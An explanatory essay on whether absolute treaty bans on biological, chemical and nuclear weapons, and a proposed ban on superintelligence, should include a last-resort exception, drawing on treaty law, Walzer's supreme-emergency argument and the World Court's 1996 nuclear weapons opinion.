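# Should absolute treaty bans have a last-resort exception? Nuclear weapons, other prohibited weapons and advanced AI

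## What an absolute ban is and where an exception can enter

An absolute ban is a treaty rule that forbids something in all circumstances, usually with the words "never under any circumstances". States have adopted such bans on biological weapons (1972), chemical weapons (1993) and nuclear weapons (2017), and some researchers and campaigners now propose one on superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics of these bans ask what happens to a party in extreme danger. One answer is a last-resort exception, a rule or practice that permits or excuses the forbidden act when a party has no other way to escape such danger.

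Suppose a state renounces nuclear weapons by joining the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (TPNW), in force since January 2021. Twenty years later, a neighbour invades, intending to destroy the state and kill much of its population. The defending army is losing and no ally is coming. The state's civilian nuclear industry holds enough material for a few weapons, and its engineers could finish one in time to stop the invasion, either by a threat or by a strike on the advancing army. The treaty prohibits the state from building the weapon, threatening to use it or using it. Whether the law ought to leave a state in that position is partly a moral question. It is also a legal one, because several different rules constrain the state and an exception to one would not necessarily change the others.

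### How a treaty binds

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the basic rules. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. A state becomes a party by consenting to the treaty, commonly by signing and later ratifying it. Once the treaty is in force for that state, the state must perform it in good faith. It cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so, so the invaded state could not rely on emergency powers in its constitution.

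A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, although its rules can come to bind other states separately as customary law. An invader may therefore never have accepted the ban that binds its victim. This is more or less the current situation under the TPNW. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, a reference volume on nuclear treaties from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists 95 signatures and 74 ratifications as of 10 March 2026, none by a nuclear-armed state.

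A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement made on signing or joining that excludes or modifies the effect of certain provisions for that state. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations are reciprocal, so a party that accepts one gains the same freedom toward the reserving state.

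The 1925 Geneva Protocol is the standard example of a ban weakened by reservations. Its text prohibited the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, with no exception for retaliation, but states added one through reservations. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the protocol and its reservations together amounted, for the United States, to a ban on first use. The drafters of the TPNW prevented this with Article 16, which rules out reservations to any of the treaty's articles.

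### What "never under any circumstances" adds

According to the U.S. government analysis, the phrase "never under any circumstances" in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which its drafters took from the convention on biological weapons, adds two things to a plain prohibition. First, it rules out retaliation with chemical weapons, even against an enemy that has used them first and never joined the convention. Second, it prevents a party from arguing that the ban doesn't apply because the situation is not a war. The Geneva Protocol covered only use in international armed conflict, whereas the newer ban also covers civil wars, domestic conflicts and state-sponsored terrorism.

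The words "never under any circumstances" probably also affect how a treaty is interpreted. The Vienna Convention requires treaties to be interpreted according to the ordinary meaning of their terms, in context and in light of their object and purpose. If a treaty merely forbids a weapon, a lawyer for the invaded state might argue that the parties never had national extinction in mind. That argument is much harder to make if the parties included those words.

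Still, the phrase binds a state only while it is a party, and the TPNW includes an article on withdrawal. Drafters can also qualify the ban elsewhere in the same text. Article 4 of the TPNW allows a nuclear-armed state to join before it has disarmed, "notwithstanding" the ban on possession, provided that it immediately takes its weapons out of operational status and destroys them by a deadline. For a limited time, a party may therefore lawfully possess nuclear weapons under a treaty that forbids possession in all circumstances. This departure is narrow, because the bans on use and threats still apply, and the drafters had to write it into the treaty.

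### One ban, several forbidden acts

Parties to the TPNW may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, transfer or receive them, or use or threaten to use them. They also may not help anyone else with a forbidden activity, seek such help, or let another state station its nuclear weapons on their territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose first article the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, bans many of the same acts. It has no express ban on threats, but it does forbid "any military preparations" to use chemical weapons.

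An exception for one of these acts may require exceptions for others. If the parties allowed only use in the last extremity, an invaded state could lawfully fire a weapon that it could not lawfully have built. For the exception to be useful, the parties would also have to allow possession before any emergency, because weapons, trained crews and plans take time to prepare. The U.S. government analysis explains that negotiators added the ban on military preparations, which may include planning, organization and training, to make a secret or sudden chemical capability harder to achieve. A last-resort right of use would give every party a reason to continue those preparations.

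The opposite arrangement, an exception for development alone, would let a state in danger build the weapon but not use it or threaten to use it. The weapon would then protect the state only if its enemy expected the state to break the rest of the treaty. Permission to start development when danger arises would also heavily favour states with a head start, meaning the people, materials or equipment that shorten the time needed to make the forbidden thing. The state in the example has reactors and engineers, but a poorer party facing the same invasion would be unable to act on the same permission.

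Defensive work is easy to confuse with an exception. The Chemical Weapons Convention expressly allows its parties to develop and use means of protection against chemical weapons. A government that makes gas masks during an invasion needs no emergency clause, because the ban does not cover gas masks.

### Self-defence and the two bodies of law on force

The invaded state would naturally reply that it is defending itself. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves an "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" if an armed attack occurs. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace and security, and a state exercising it must immediately report its actions to the Council. Governments rely on the article in current conflicts. According to the Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained*, the Council condemned Iranian missile and drone strikes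 across the Gulf in March 2026 and reaffirmed the right of the seven states under attack to defend themselves.

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows an invaded state to fight but does not mention weapons. On their face, its opening words, "Nothing in the present Charter", prevent only the Charter from limiting this right, not other treaties the state has joined. Lawyers disagree about whether the word "inherent" protects the right from those treaties too.

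This rests on a division between two bodies of law. *Jus ad bellum*, which includes Article 51, governs when a state may resort to force. *Jus in bello*, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight once force is in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect the victims of war, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on international armed conflict that the rules on how to fight bind both sides whatever the justice of their causes. Military necessity does not permit a measure that those rules prohibit, and one side's violations do not release the other. The ICRC adds that a government may suspend some human rights obligations in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but may never suspend humanitarian law, because states designed that law for emergencies.

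On this view, a right to defend oneself does not make every weapon lawful. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, took the same position in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It said that force that is proportionate as self-defence must also meet the requirements of the law of armed conflict, in a passage Robert Kolb (2025) quotes in *Exceptions to the Separation Between the Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello*. Kolb, who teaches international law at Geneva, treats the separation between the law on when states may use force and the law of armed conflict as the rule. He does find places where one influences the other, for instance in the law of neutrality, but he thinks these occur mainly where humanitarian concerns are less acute.

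Thomas Wheatley, a US Army captain who teaches law at West Point, disagrees in *The Myth of Jus ad Bellum–Jus in Bello Purity* (2025). He accepts that a just cause does not exempt a state from the laws of war, but he denies that any binding source makes those laws absolutely separate from the law on when a state may go to war. He calls it absurd to read the law as requiring a state to accept its own destruction. Much of his argument concerns rules whose terms leave room for judgment. For example, the law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is "excessive" relative to the military advantage, and he argues that a state fighting for survival may count more harm as acceptable than a state on a peacekeeping mission.

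That may be right about elastic terms, but an absolute ban has none, since "never under any circumstances" does not expand as the stakes rise. Another of Wheatley's examples seems to count against him. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions restricts the destruction of foodstuffs but makes an exception for a state defending its own territory. Its negotiators evidently knew how to write a self-defence exception, which makes it harder to find an unwritten one in a treaty whose drafters wrote "never". This does not answer his broader claim that no law can require national suicide. Jasmine Moussa argues against that view in *Can jus ad bellum override jus in bello?*. She defends the separation between the law on resorting to force and the law on conduct in war because it guarantees that the rules of conduct apply regardless of the cause of a conflict.

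The separation argument is also limited, however, because it concerns conduct in war. A ban on developing or possessing a weapon also applies in peacetime, so the obstacle to those acts is simply the promise the state made.

### Four ways an exception can operate

The most direct way to create an exception is to write it into the treaty or a party's reservation. If its conditions are met, the act is lawful and there is no breach to excuse. The parties settle those conditions in advance and must also settle who decides whether they are met. A clause that leaves the decision to the party invoking it is called self-judging.

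Alternatively, the ban can stay absolute, and a state that breaks it can offer an excuse afterwards. The invaded state builds its weapon in violation of the treaty, survives, and then pleads necessity, claiming that the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. When it builds the weapon, it doesn't know whether anyone will accept that plea. The Vienna Convention expressly leaves questions of state responsibility to other law, so a state can raise the plea even if the treaty has no exception.

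A state may also try to withdraw from the treaty or suspend it, which means to stop applying it for a time while remaining a party. Article 17 of the TPNW lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Withdrawal takes effect twelve months after notice, but a state that is party to an armed conflict at that point remains bound until it is no longer party to one. The invaded state would thus have to wait a year, and would still be bound if the war was going on. Suspension would help little more, because the Vienna Convention lets a party suspend a treaty in response to another party's material breach, and an invader that never joined the treaty cannot breach it.

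The last form is silence, in which the law neither permits the extreme case nor clearly forbids it. In the main example, the 1996 opinion, the judges could not reach "a definitive conclusion" on whether a state whose survival was at stake could lawfully use nuclear weapons. A desperate state can use this silence to argue that it is acting lawfully, and other states have no assurance about what it will do.

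### Exploitable, empty, or both

Two objections apply to all four forms. The first is that a party can exploit an exception by using it, or credibly claiming it, when the danger it was written for is absent. A government that wants a weapon for prestige or coercion can describe a rival's build-up as a threat to its survival and cite intelligence that it declines to publish. If the clause is self-judging, other parties have no agreed way to overrule the government's claim. Even without claiming a crisis, a government can exploit the clause by keeping laboratories and stockpiles on the ground that it might one day qualify.

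The other objection is that an exception will have no effect, because its conditions can never be met or because a state that met them would act the same way without it. Judge Carl-August Fleischhauer, quoted by Wheatley, wrote in the 1996 case that no legal system may demand "the self-abandonment, the suicide, of one of its subjects". He meant this as a reason to read the law permissively, but it also raises doubt about whether permission matters. If a government about to lose its country will build the bomb anyway, a clause allowing it does not change what happens.

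The objections that the clause does too much and that it does nothing can both be true of one clause, because they concern different times and different parties. A clause permitting nuclear weapons "when the survival of the state is at stake" may have no effect on the invaded state, which would have acted anyway or has nothing to build a weapon with. But in the decades before the invasion, the clause gives other parties a justification for staying able to build a weapon quickly.

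Redrafting the clause often reduces one problem but worsens the other. Requiring the Security Council to confirm the emergency first would stop most false claims, but an invader that is a permanent member could veto the confirmation and leave the invaded state without permission. Letting each state judge for itself would give the invaded state permission in time, but it would also give permission to any government willing to claim the same emergency.

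## The moral argument from supreme emergency

A last-resort exception needs a moral justification, and the best-known one comes from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer, an American political theorist, thinks that armies may not deliberately attack civilians, even those of an aggressor, but that a government may override this rule in what he calls a supreme emergency. He is writing about the bombing of cities and says little about treaties. But the rule against killing the innocent is one of the most serious moral rules. If extreme danger can override that rule, it can presumably override a promise not to build a weapon.

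### Walzer's two conditions

The phrase "supreme emergency" comes from Winston Churchill, who used it in 1939 when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway and cut Germany off from Swedish iron ore. Walzer thinks he misused it. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and Churchill was hoping for a quick victory, not trying to escape defeat.

Walzer calls an emergency supreme only if the danger is both close and of an exceptional kind. If a terrible danger is still distant, there is time to try something else. If the danger is close but ordinary, such as the loss of a province or a heavy indemnity, the nation can live with defeat. Walzer is arguing against Stanley Baldwin, the British politician, who predicted in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall would use any weapon he had, whatever he had promised. Baldwin's prediction is an early form of the objection that an exception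 is empty. Walzer replies that desperate people don't always break the rule, since we sometimes expect people to die rather than kill the innocent, and some of them do.

The exceptional danger he has in mind is Nazism. He then asks whether a threat to one nation alone would be enough, if it was a threat of enslavement or extermination, and is "inclined to answer this question affirmatively, though not without hesitation and worry". Leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, he thinks, but they may not sacrifice their countrymen. The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

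1. Civilians keep their right against attack even when their government is fighting an unjust war.
2. Some outcomes, such as the massacre or enslavement of a people, are so bad that a government may not accept them for the sake of a moral rule.
3. Such an outcome is close, and attacking civilians offers the only real chance of preventing it.
4. The government may therefore attack them, and perhaps must.
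5. The attack still violates the victims' rights, and the leaders who order it are guilty of a crime.

Someone who only added up costs and benefits would stop at the fourth step. Walzer insists on the fifth because he thinks the victims have lost none of their rights. He rejects the idea that German civilians counted for less than French ones.

### The bombing of German cities

In June 1940, British orders still required bomber crews to identify a target and aim at it. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, the orders were to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 the aiming points were residential districts, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought that bombing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. Walzer, relying on the figures available in the 1970s, estimates that the bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

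With the technology of the time, Britain could either bomb cities or give up its only means of attacking Germany. Its bombers could operate effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes on a raid attacked their target, and that only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point, or about two in nine overall.

Walzer imagines himself in Churchill's position and describes the decision to bomb as a wager. He would be committing a definite crime in the hope of preventing an immeasurable evil, without knowing whether the crime was necessary or would work. He thinks he would have to accept the wager, provided that he had looked for alternatives, had taken the best advice he could find and was not hysterical or self-serving about the danger. He declines to give probabilities and says only that the bombing was more justifiable the more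 certain a German victory seemed without it.

By July 1942 Churchill was saying that bombing had been Britain's plan for victory when it was fighting alone, but that Soviet resistance and American entry into the war had opened up other possibilities. Walzer thinks Britain should have stopped bombing cities at that point. Instead the raids grew until the spring of 1945, and officials now defended them as a way to end the war sooner. Most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after the justification had lapsed. So even in the best case for the exemption, a government with a valid claim kept using it for almost three years after the claim had expired.

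On this view, the United States did not face a supreme emergency when it dropped atomic bombs on Japan. Defenders of the bombing argued that an invasion would have killed far more people, but a government cannot justify one terrible act by saying that it would otherwise commit another. The United States would itself have been the invader, in pursuit of an unconditional surrender that Walzer thinks it should not have demanded.

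The same chapter describes a case more relevant to a ban on development. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb were refugees from Europe who feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 the Allies discovered that German scientists had made little progress. The emergency that had justified the project was over, but the work was largely finished and politicians controlled the result. Albert Einstein later said that he would never have "lifted a finger" if he had known that the Germans would fail. Even when everyone who invokes an exception for development is sincere, the weapon may remain after the danger has passed.

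### Two later versions

In *Emergency Ethics*, a lecture at the U.S. Air Force Academy in 1988, Walzer restated the argument as a conflict between two moralities. In normal times, including most of wartime, rights determine what armies may do. When a community's deepest values are radically at risk, a "utilitarianism of extremity" takes over, and leaders may do whatever is necessary to avoid the disaster, so long as they don't cause a worse one. Walzer does not trust such calculations at other times, because each side exaggerates its own benefits and discounts the enemy's losses until no enemy life has any value. He admits that he cannot reconcile the two moralities. As a safeguard, he argues that leaders should be overwhelmingly certain, like jurors in a capital case, and that everyone else should be suspicious of leaders who are too easily convinced.

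In *50 Years After Hiroshima*, John Rawls (1995) defends a narrower exemption for "extreme crisis". His rules of war are for decent democratic societies fighting states that are not democratic. He thinks Germany could not be allowed to win because of the place of constitutional democracy in European culture and the peculiar evil of Nazism. Against a less extreme enemy that offered moderate terms, a democratic people might do better to accept defeat. In his view, Britain's exemption ended when the Soviet Union had clearly survived the first German assault, which might mean late 1941 or the summer of 1942 and certainly no later than Stalingrad. He thinks the United States never had an exemption against Japan. Rawls also holds that the exemption depends on whether certain objective circumstances exist, which takes judgment to determine, and not on a balance of interests.

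Vicente Medina objects in *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach* that the exemption treats innocent people merely as means, which Rawls's own Kantian theory of justice forbids. A treaty would also face a practical problem, because the parties would have to agree on which of them were decent democracies.

### Where the threshold lies

These positions resemble what philosophers call threshold deontology. A deontologist thinks that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would lead to the best outcome. A threshold deontologist adds that such acts become permissible when the harm of not doing them is great enough. In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Larry Alexander (2000) uses the example of the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who holds that one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but may,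 and perhaps must, do so to save a sufficiently large number.

Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives. Terrorists are holding hostages in a building and will kill them all unless an official kills one innocent person outside. With 999 hostages, the official must refuse and let them all die, but with 1,000, the official may kill. A volunteer who walked in and became the thousandth hostage would make the killing permissible, and so could save everyone in the building.

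Odd results also arise above the threshold. Alexander describes the threshold as the point where consequentialist principles override deontological ones. If only the totals matter from then on, the official could kill 900 people to save 1,000. One could avoid this by requiring 1,000 lives saved for each person killed.

| People killed | People saved | If 1,000 lives in total are enough | If each killing must save 1,000 |
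|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 1 | 1,000 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 900 | 1,000 | Permitted | Forbidden |

Applied to all 300,000 German deaths, the stricter rule would have required the bombing to save 300 million people. A ratio of 50 lives saved per killing would have required it to save 15 million. Whether the bombing was justified therefore depends heavily on the ratio, and it is hard to see what the ratio is based on.

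Anthony Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, turns this into a general objection. He describes a series of 400 cases, from murdering one person to save one other to murdering one person to save 400. If the murder is wrong in the first case and right in the last, there seems to be some case at which it becomes right. Any choice of that case looks arbitrary, yet the difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary. Ellis traces the problem to the theory itself, because a deontologist says that the wrongness of murder does not come from its consequences, and then proposes to weigh that wrongness against consequences without explaining how the two can be measured on a common scale.

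Some defenders reply that a wise person would use judgment. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because the defenders have not said what considerations that judgment would weigh. Others say that there is a correct number which we don't know. Ellis finds that hard to believe, because it is unclear what further fact about the 27th case anyone could discover. The most popular reply is that no single number marks the change, but that this doesn't rule out a threshold, just as the vagueness of "heap" doesn't show that there are no heaps. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a collection edited by Heidi Hurd, addresses Alexander's charge that thresholds are ad hoc additions to save a theory from counterexamples. It argues that whether they are ad hoc depends on how one understands a more basic issue in deontology.

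The objection is strong against any precise threshold but weaker against the claim that a threshold exists somewhere, because the alternatives are also hard to accept. An absolute prohibition would forbid killing one innocent person even to save a million, while having no prohibition would allow killing one to save two. But saying that the threshold is vague does not explain why it lies in one region rather than another, and a government in a crisis would have a strong incentive to set it low enough to permit what it wanted to do.

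### The absolutist case

An absolutist does not have to defend a threshold. Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, made the absolutist case in *Mr Truman's Degree*, a pamphlet protesting against Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree in 1956. She was not a pacifist, and she accepted that a soldier may sometimes attack a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. But she argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is murder, and that Truman had chosen to do this. She granted that the atomic bombs probably saved many lives in the circumstances, which the Allies had helped to create by insisting on unconditional surrender.

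The charge that absolutists would let a whole people die to keep one leader's hands clean is less fair than it sounds. The enemy who carries out a massacre is responsible for it, and a leader who refuses to commit another is thinking of its victims as well as his own conscience. His duty to protect his countrymen is a duty to use permissible means, just as a mother has a special duty to save her sick child but may not kill a neighbour's child for the organs. Absolutists can also point out that leaders who allow themselves exceptions tend to misjudge them, as Churchill did in 1939 and again after 1942. But their argument doesn't depend on this, because they would reject the killing even if the leader's judgment were perfect.

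John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) that Western deterrence depended on a real intention to kill Soviet civilians under certain conditions. Because they held that it is always wrong to intend to kill the innocent, they concluded that the West had to give up its deterrent, even if the Soviet Union kept its own and came to dominate the West. They also denied that anyone could show Soviet domination to be the greater evil, because lives, liberty and the guilt of mass murder cannot be measured on a common scale.

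In *War and Massacre* (1972), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel sympathizes with absolutism but is less sure that it always leaves an option that isn't wrong. An absolute rule governs what a person does to others, so it can forbid murder without requiring people to prevent murder by any means. Yet he thinks that when the consequences of obeying the rule are terrible enough, obeying it may be wrong as well. A leader could then, through no fault of his own, face a choice in which every option is wrong. Many philosophers find this incoherent because they think people can only be obliged to do what they are able to do. Nagel suspects that even a decent person cannot always avoid guilt.

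### Objections to the exemption

In ordinary life, a person under attack may not kill an innocent bystander to survive. Walzer has some difficulty explaining why a nation may. He considers the argument that a nation may violate the rights of fewer people to save more, but he doubts that large nations have greater rights than small ones. He also denies that communities have transcendent value. In the end he says that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is "literally unbearable".

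That argument is persuasive about massacre but less so about the loss of a state, which its people can survive. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist in 1993 and its citizens carried on in two new countries. Igor Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, prefers a narrower exception for "moral disaster", meaning the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. The invaded state described earlier would qualify because its neighbour intends to kill much of its population, but a state that faced only annexation would not. William Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the original version partly by its emphasis on the value of political community, so the two disagree about how much a shared political life is worth apart from the lives of the people who share it.

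If communities matter, it is also unclear why only those with a state may claim the exemption. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady raised this problem in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* (2004). A stateless people can face extermination too, and usually has fewer ways to resist. Yet Walzer condemns terrorism by such groups while excusing British bombing that he himself calls terror bombing. Coady thinks consistency requires either extending the exemption or abandoning it. He would abandon it because so many groups would sincerely believe they qualified.

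The side in the wrong might also qualify for the supreme emergency exemption. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether our enemies could use it as well. *How Just War Theory May Survive* restricts the exemption to nations that already have a just cause for war. That condition is easy to add in theory, but governments at war nearly always believe that their cause is just.

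In *Supreme Emergencies Revisited* (2006), the Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman asks whether the attack must be likely to work. Killing civilians for no military benefit is murder, however desperate the killers are. Walzer asks the reader to suppose, but doesn't show, that the chance of defeating Germany would have fallen radically without the bombing. He also mentions that many experts think attacks on oil refineries would have ended the war sooner. But a strict requirement of likely success would rule out most desperate measures, since they usually have poor odds. A reasonable compromise is to demand better odds as the number of victims rises, although this brings back the difficulty of choosing numbers.

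The deepest disagreement is about whether the exemption makes sense at all. Alex Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, objects that it contradicts the theory of rights that the rest of Walzer's ethics depends on. Christopher Toner argues in *Just War and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* (2005) that just war theorists should reject it. Michael Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, argues that it comes too late, because leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to act in ways that they know will kill innocent people, whether or not they intend the deaths. If so, supreme emergencies are common in war, although the exemption is meant for rare cases.

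Defenders have tried to explain the exemption. Stephen Coleman, in *Even Dirtier Hands in War* (2015), argues that it needs no special rules beyond those that already explain when violating a right is justified. Lund thinks that Walzer confines the exemption tightly and that it fits Walzer's belief in several moral principles that can conflict. In *The Morality of War* (2006), the Canadian philosopher Brian Orend calls supreme emergency a moral tragedy in which attacking civilians and letting one's own people die are both wrong. On his view, others may excuse leaders who attack under such duress, but the attack is not justified. This is probably the most coherent version, but it is the least useful to someone who wants a written exception, because a person who needs an excuse has done something the rule forbids.

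### Deterrence as a permanent emergency

Nuclear deterrence stretches the argument much further. A government that threatens to destroy an enemy's cities in retaliation intends, under certain conditions, to kill millions of innocent people. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared this to preventing road accidents by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Walzer thinks the comparison is imperfect because the hostages of deterrence lead normal lives and most of them barely notice the threat, but he agrees that the threat is immoral. He also rejects Ramsey's alternative, which was to threaten only military targets and let the prospect of civilian deaths nearby deter the enemy. Those deaths cannot be called a side effect if the strategy relies on them for deterrence.

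He nonetheless concludes that deterrence may be necessary for now, because a country can defend itself against an enemy willing to use nuclear weapons only by threatening to reply in kind. He writes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition."

Both of Walzer's original conditions are looser here. A danger that lasts for decades is imminent only in the sense that it could arrive any day. The enemy also no longer has to resemble the Nazis. Walzer says it is enough that a nation would lose values central to its independence if it surrendered. He also says that any state that has a nuclear-armed adversary and can build a bomb will probably build one. The moral case for each new nuclear state is the same as for the first. An exception to a nuclear ban on these terms would always cover every state with a nuclear-armed rival.

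However, he is defending a threat rather than an attack, and a lesser wrong may need less justification. He also says states must look for ways out of deterrence and take risks to find them. A disarmament treaty could be one way out.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a leader who can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would do great harm to innocent people for no good purpose. Yet forming the intention seems right, because it would probably prevent the attack, and then nobody would die. This conflicts with the plausible principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows it would be wrong to do.

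Kavka gives up the principle for such cases. Intentions usually matter because they lead to actions, but a deterrent intention frightens the adversary whether or not the action follows. A rational and good leader, however, could not form the intention, since he would know that he had conclusive reasons not to carry it out, so he would have to make himself a worse person to do the right thing. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez keep the principle and conclude that deterrence is wrong. Handing the decision to a machine would not avoid the problem. Walzer says that the people who designed a computer to retaliate automatically would still have intended the attack.

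If Kavka is right, the parties to a ban might have reason to let states possess the weapons and threaten to use them in an emergency, while forbidding use in all circumstances. But such a clause, like an exception for development alone, would protect a state only if its adversary expected it to break the treaty.

### From a permissible act to a treaty clause

If the argument is sound, a leader in Churchill's position in 1940 is morally permitted to do something terrible, and by extension the invaded state may build its bomb. Its case is easier than Britain's in one respect, because if it used the bomb only against an advancing army far from any town, it would break a promise without aiming at civilians. Walzer doubts, however, that a nuclear war would stay so limited.

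Even if an act could be morally right in a supreme emergency, that does not mean a treaty should permit it. Someone can think that torture could be right in a single extreme case and still want the law to forbid it. The moral argument also does not settle what the World Court meant in 1996 by an "extreme circumstance" of self-defence. A leader deciding whether to break a rule can look at the actual danger and alternatives, but states drafting a clause do not know who will invoke it or when. If they wrote it for Churchill's situation in 1940, he could also have invoked it in 1939 or 1944.

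The drafters do have one advantage over the moral philosopher. Ellis contrasts his series of murder examples with speeding to get a heart attack victim to hospital. People disagree about when that is excusable, but the disagreement is manageable because a speed limit aims to reduce the risk of death and injury, and the excuse appeals to the same aim. A weapons ban also has an aim, so its parties can ask whether a ban with the clause would leave people safer than a ban without it, and they don't have to find the exact point at which building a forbidden weapon becomes right.

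## The World Court's 1996 opinion on the survival of a state

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, also called the World Court, whether international law ever permits a state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Court answered on 8 July 1996 but could not reach a conclusion about a state fighting for its survival. No treaty then banned nuclear weapons everywhere, so the judges had to work from the UN Charter, the laws of war and the practice of states.

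An advisory opinion gives legal advice to a UN body and does not settle a dispute between states. According to the United Nations' case summary, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), some states wanted the Court to refuse the request. They said that the question was vague, that answering it would mean speculating or making new law, and that an opinion might harm disarmament talks. The Court voted thirteen to one to answer, but warned that it might not be able to give a complete answer.

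### How the Court reached its answer

In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice first decided which law was relevant. Opponents of nuclear weapons had argued that using them would violate the right to life and several environmental treaties. The Court replied that the laws of war determine which killings in war are arbitrary, and it doubted that states had meant their environmental treaties to take away their right of self-defence. That left the UN Charter's rules on force, the law of armed conflict and any treaties specifically about nuclear weapons.

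Self-defence under the Charter must be necessary and proportionate to the attack, whatever weapon a state uses. The Court said proportionality might not rule out nuclear weapons in every case, but a state considering them had to bear in mind their nature and profound risks.

The judges then looked for a rule specific to nuclear weapons. They found unanimously that no treaty or custom specifically authorizes their use. The lack of authorization didn't make their use illegal, because the Court also said that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them. By eleven votes to three, the Court found no comprehensive and universal prohibition. States had banned biological and chemical weapons by treaty but had not done the same for nuclear weapons. In the Court's view, the treaties against acquiring, testing or deploying nuclear weapons foreshadowed a general ban but did not amount to one.

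A ban could also have existed in customary law, which requires a general practice among states and a belief that the law demands it, known as *opinio juris*. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Opponents of nuclear weapons saw this as evidence of a legal duty not to use them, while defenders of deterrence said that circumstances justifying use had fortunately not arisen. Because states were divided, the Court could not find a shared belief in such a duty.

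The Court then turned to humanitarian law, under which states may never attack civilians or use weapons that cannot distinguish them from military targets, and may not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. Russia, Britain and the United States all accepted that these rules apply to nuclear weapons, according to extracts in the ICRC's casebook. States disagreed about whether any nuclear weapon could comply with them. Some pointed to small, "clean" weapons, but the Court noted that none had specified what circumstances would justify using one, or whether doing so would tend to lead to all-out nuclear war. In paragraph 95 it called the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the laws of war, but said it lacked the basis to conclude that every use would be illegal.

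Up to this point, the Court's doubt was largely about what the weapons could do. In paragraph 96, the Court added that it could not lose sight of "the fundamental right of every State to survival", or ignore the policy of deterrence that many states had followed for years. It also noted that nuclear powers had attached conditions to their promises not to use the weapons. In paragraph 97, it concluded that it could not say definitively whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its very survival was at stake.

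In its formal answer, paragraph 105(2)E, the Court says that threatening or using nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but that it cannot decide whether either would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that puts "the very survival of a State" at stake. Paragraph 97 covers only the use of nuclear weapons by a state whose own survival is in danger. The formal answer is a little broader because it also covers threats, and "a State" could include an ally.

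### A tie that hides the disagreements

The fourteen judges split seven to seven on paragraph 105(2)E, and it passed on the casting vote of the President, Mohammed Bedjaoui, who had already voted in favour. The tie is misleading because the judges had to vote on the paragraph's two sentences together. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* explains that he agreed with the first sentence, apart from the word "generally", but voted against the paragraph because of the second. Judge Abdul Koroma took the same position, and Judge Christopher Weeramantry thought nuclear weapons were always illegal. At least ten of the fourteen judges therefore thought that using nuclear weapons was unlawful at least as a general rule.

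These three dissenters wanted a stricter answer, though they argued for it differently. As the United Nations summarizes his opinion, Weeramantry held that no credible legal system could permit an act capable of destroying the civilization it belongs to. He thought such a rule might suit a suicide club, but not international law. Koroma relied more on the weapons' known effects and thought their use could never comply with humanitarian law. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1996) stresses that the President's casting vote secured the finding he rejected. He also complained that the Court had answered a question about weapons by discussing the survival of states, and that its answer let a state inclined to use nuclear weapons judge for itself whether doing so was lawful.

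Shahabuddeen thought the lack of a specific ban did not by itself make nuclear weapons lawful. In his view, a state needs positive authorization for an act that could have global consequences, and no rule gives it. He also argued that the UN Charter assumes humanity will continue to exist, since without people there would be no states to hold rights. This argument is strong against a large nuclear war but weaker against the use of a single small weapon, unless even that carries a real risk of escalation, as opponents of nuclear weapons claimed.

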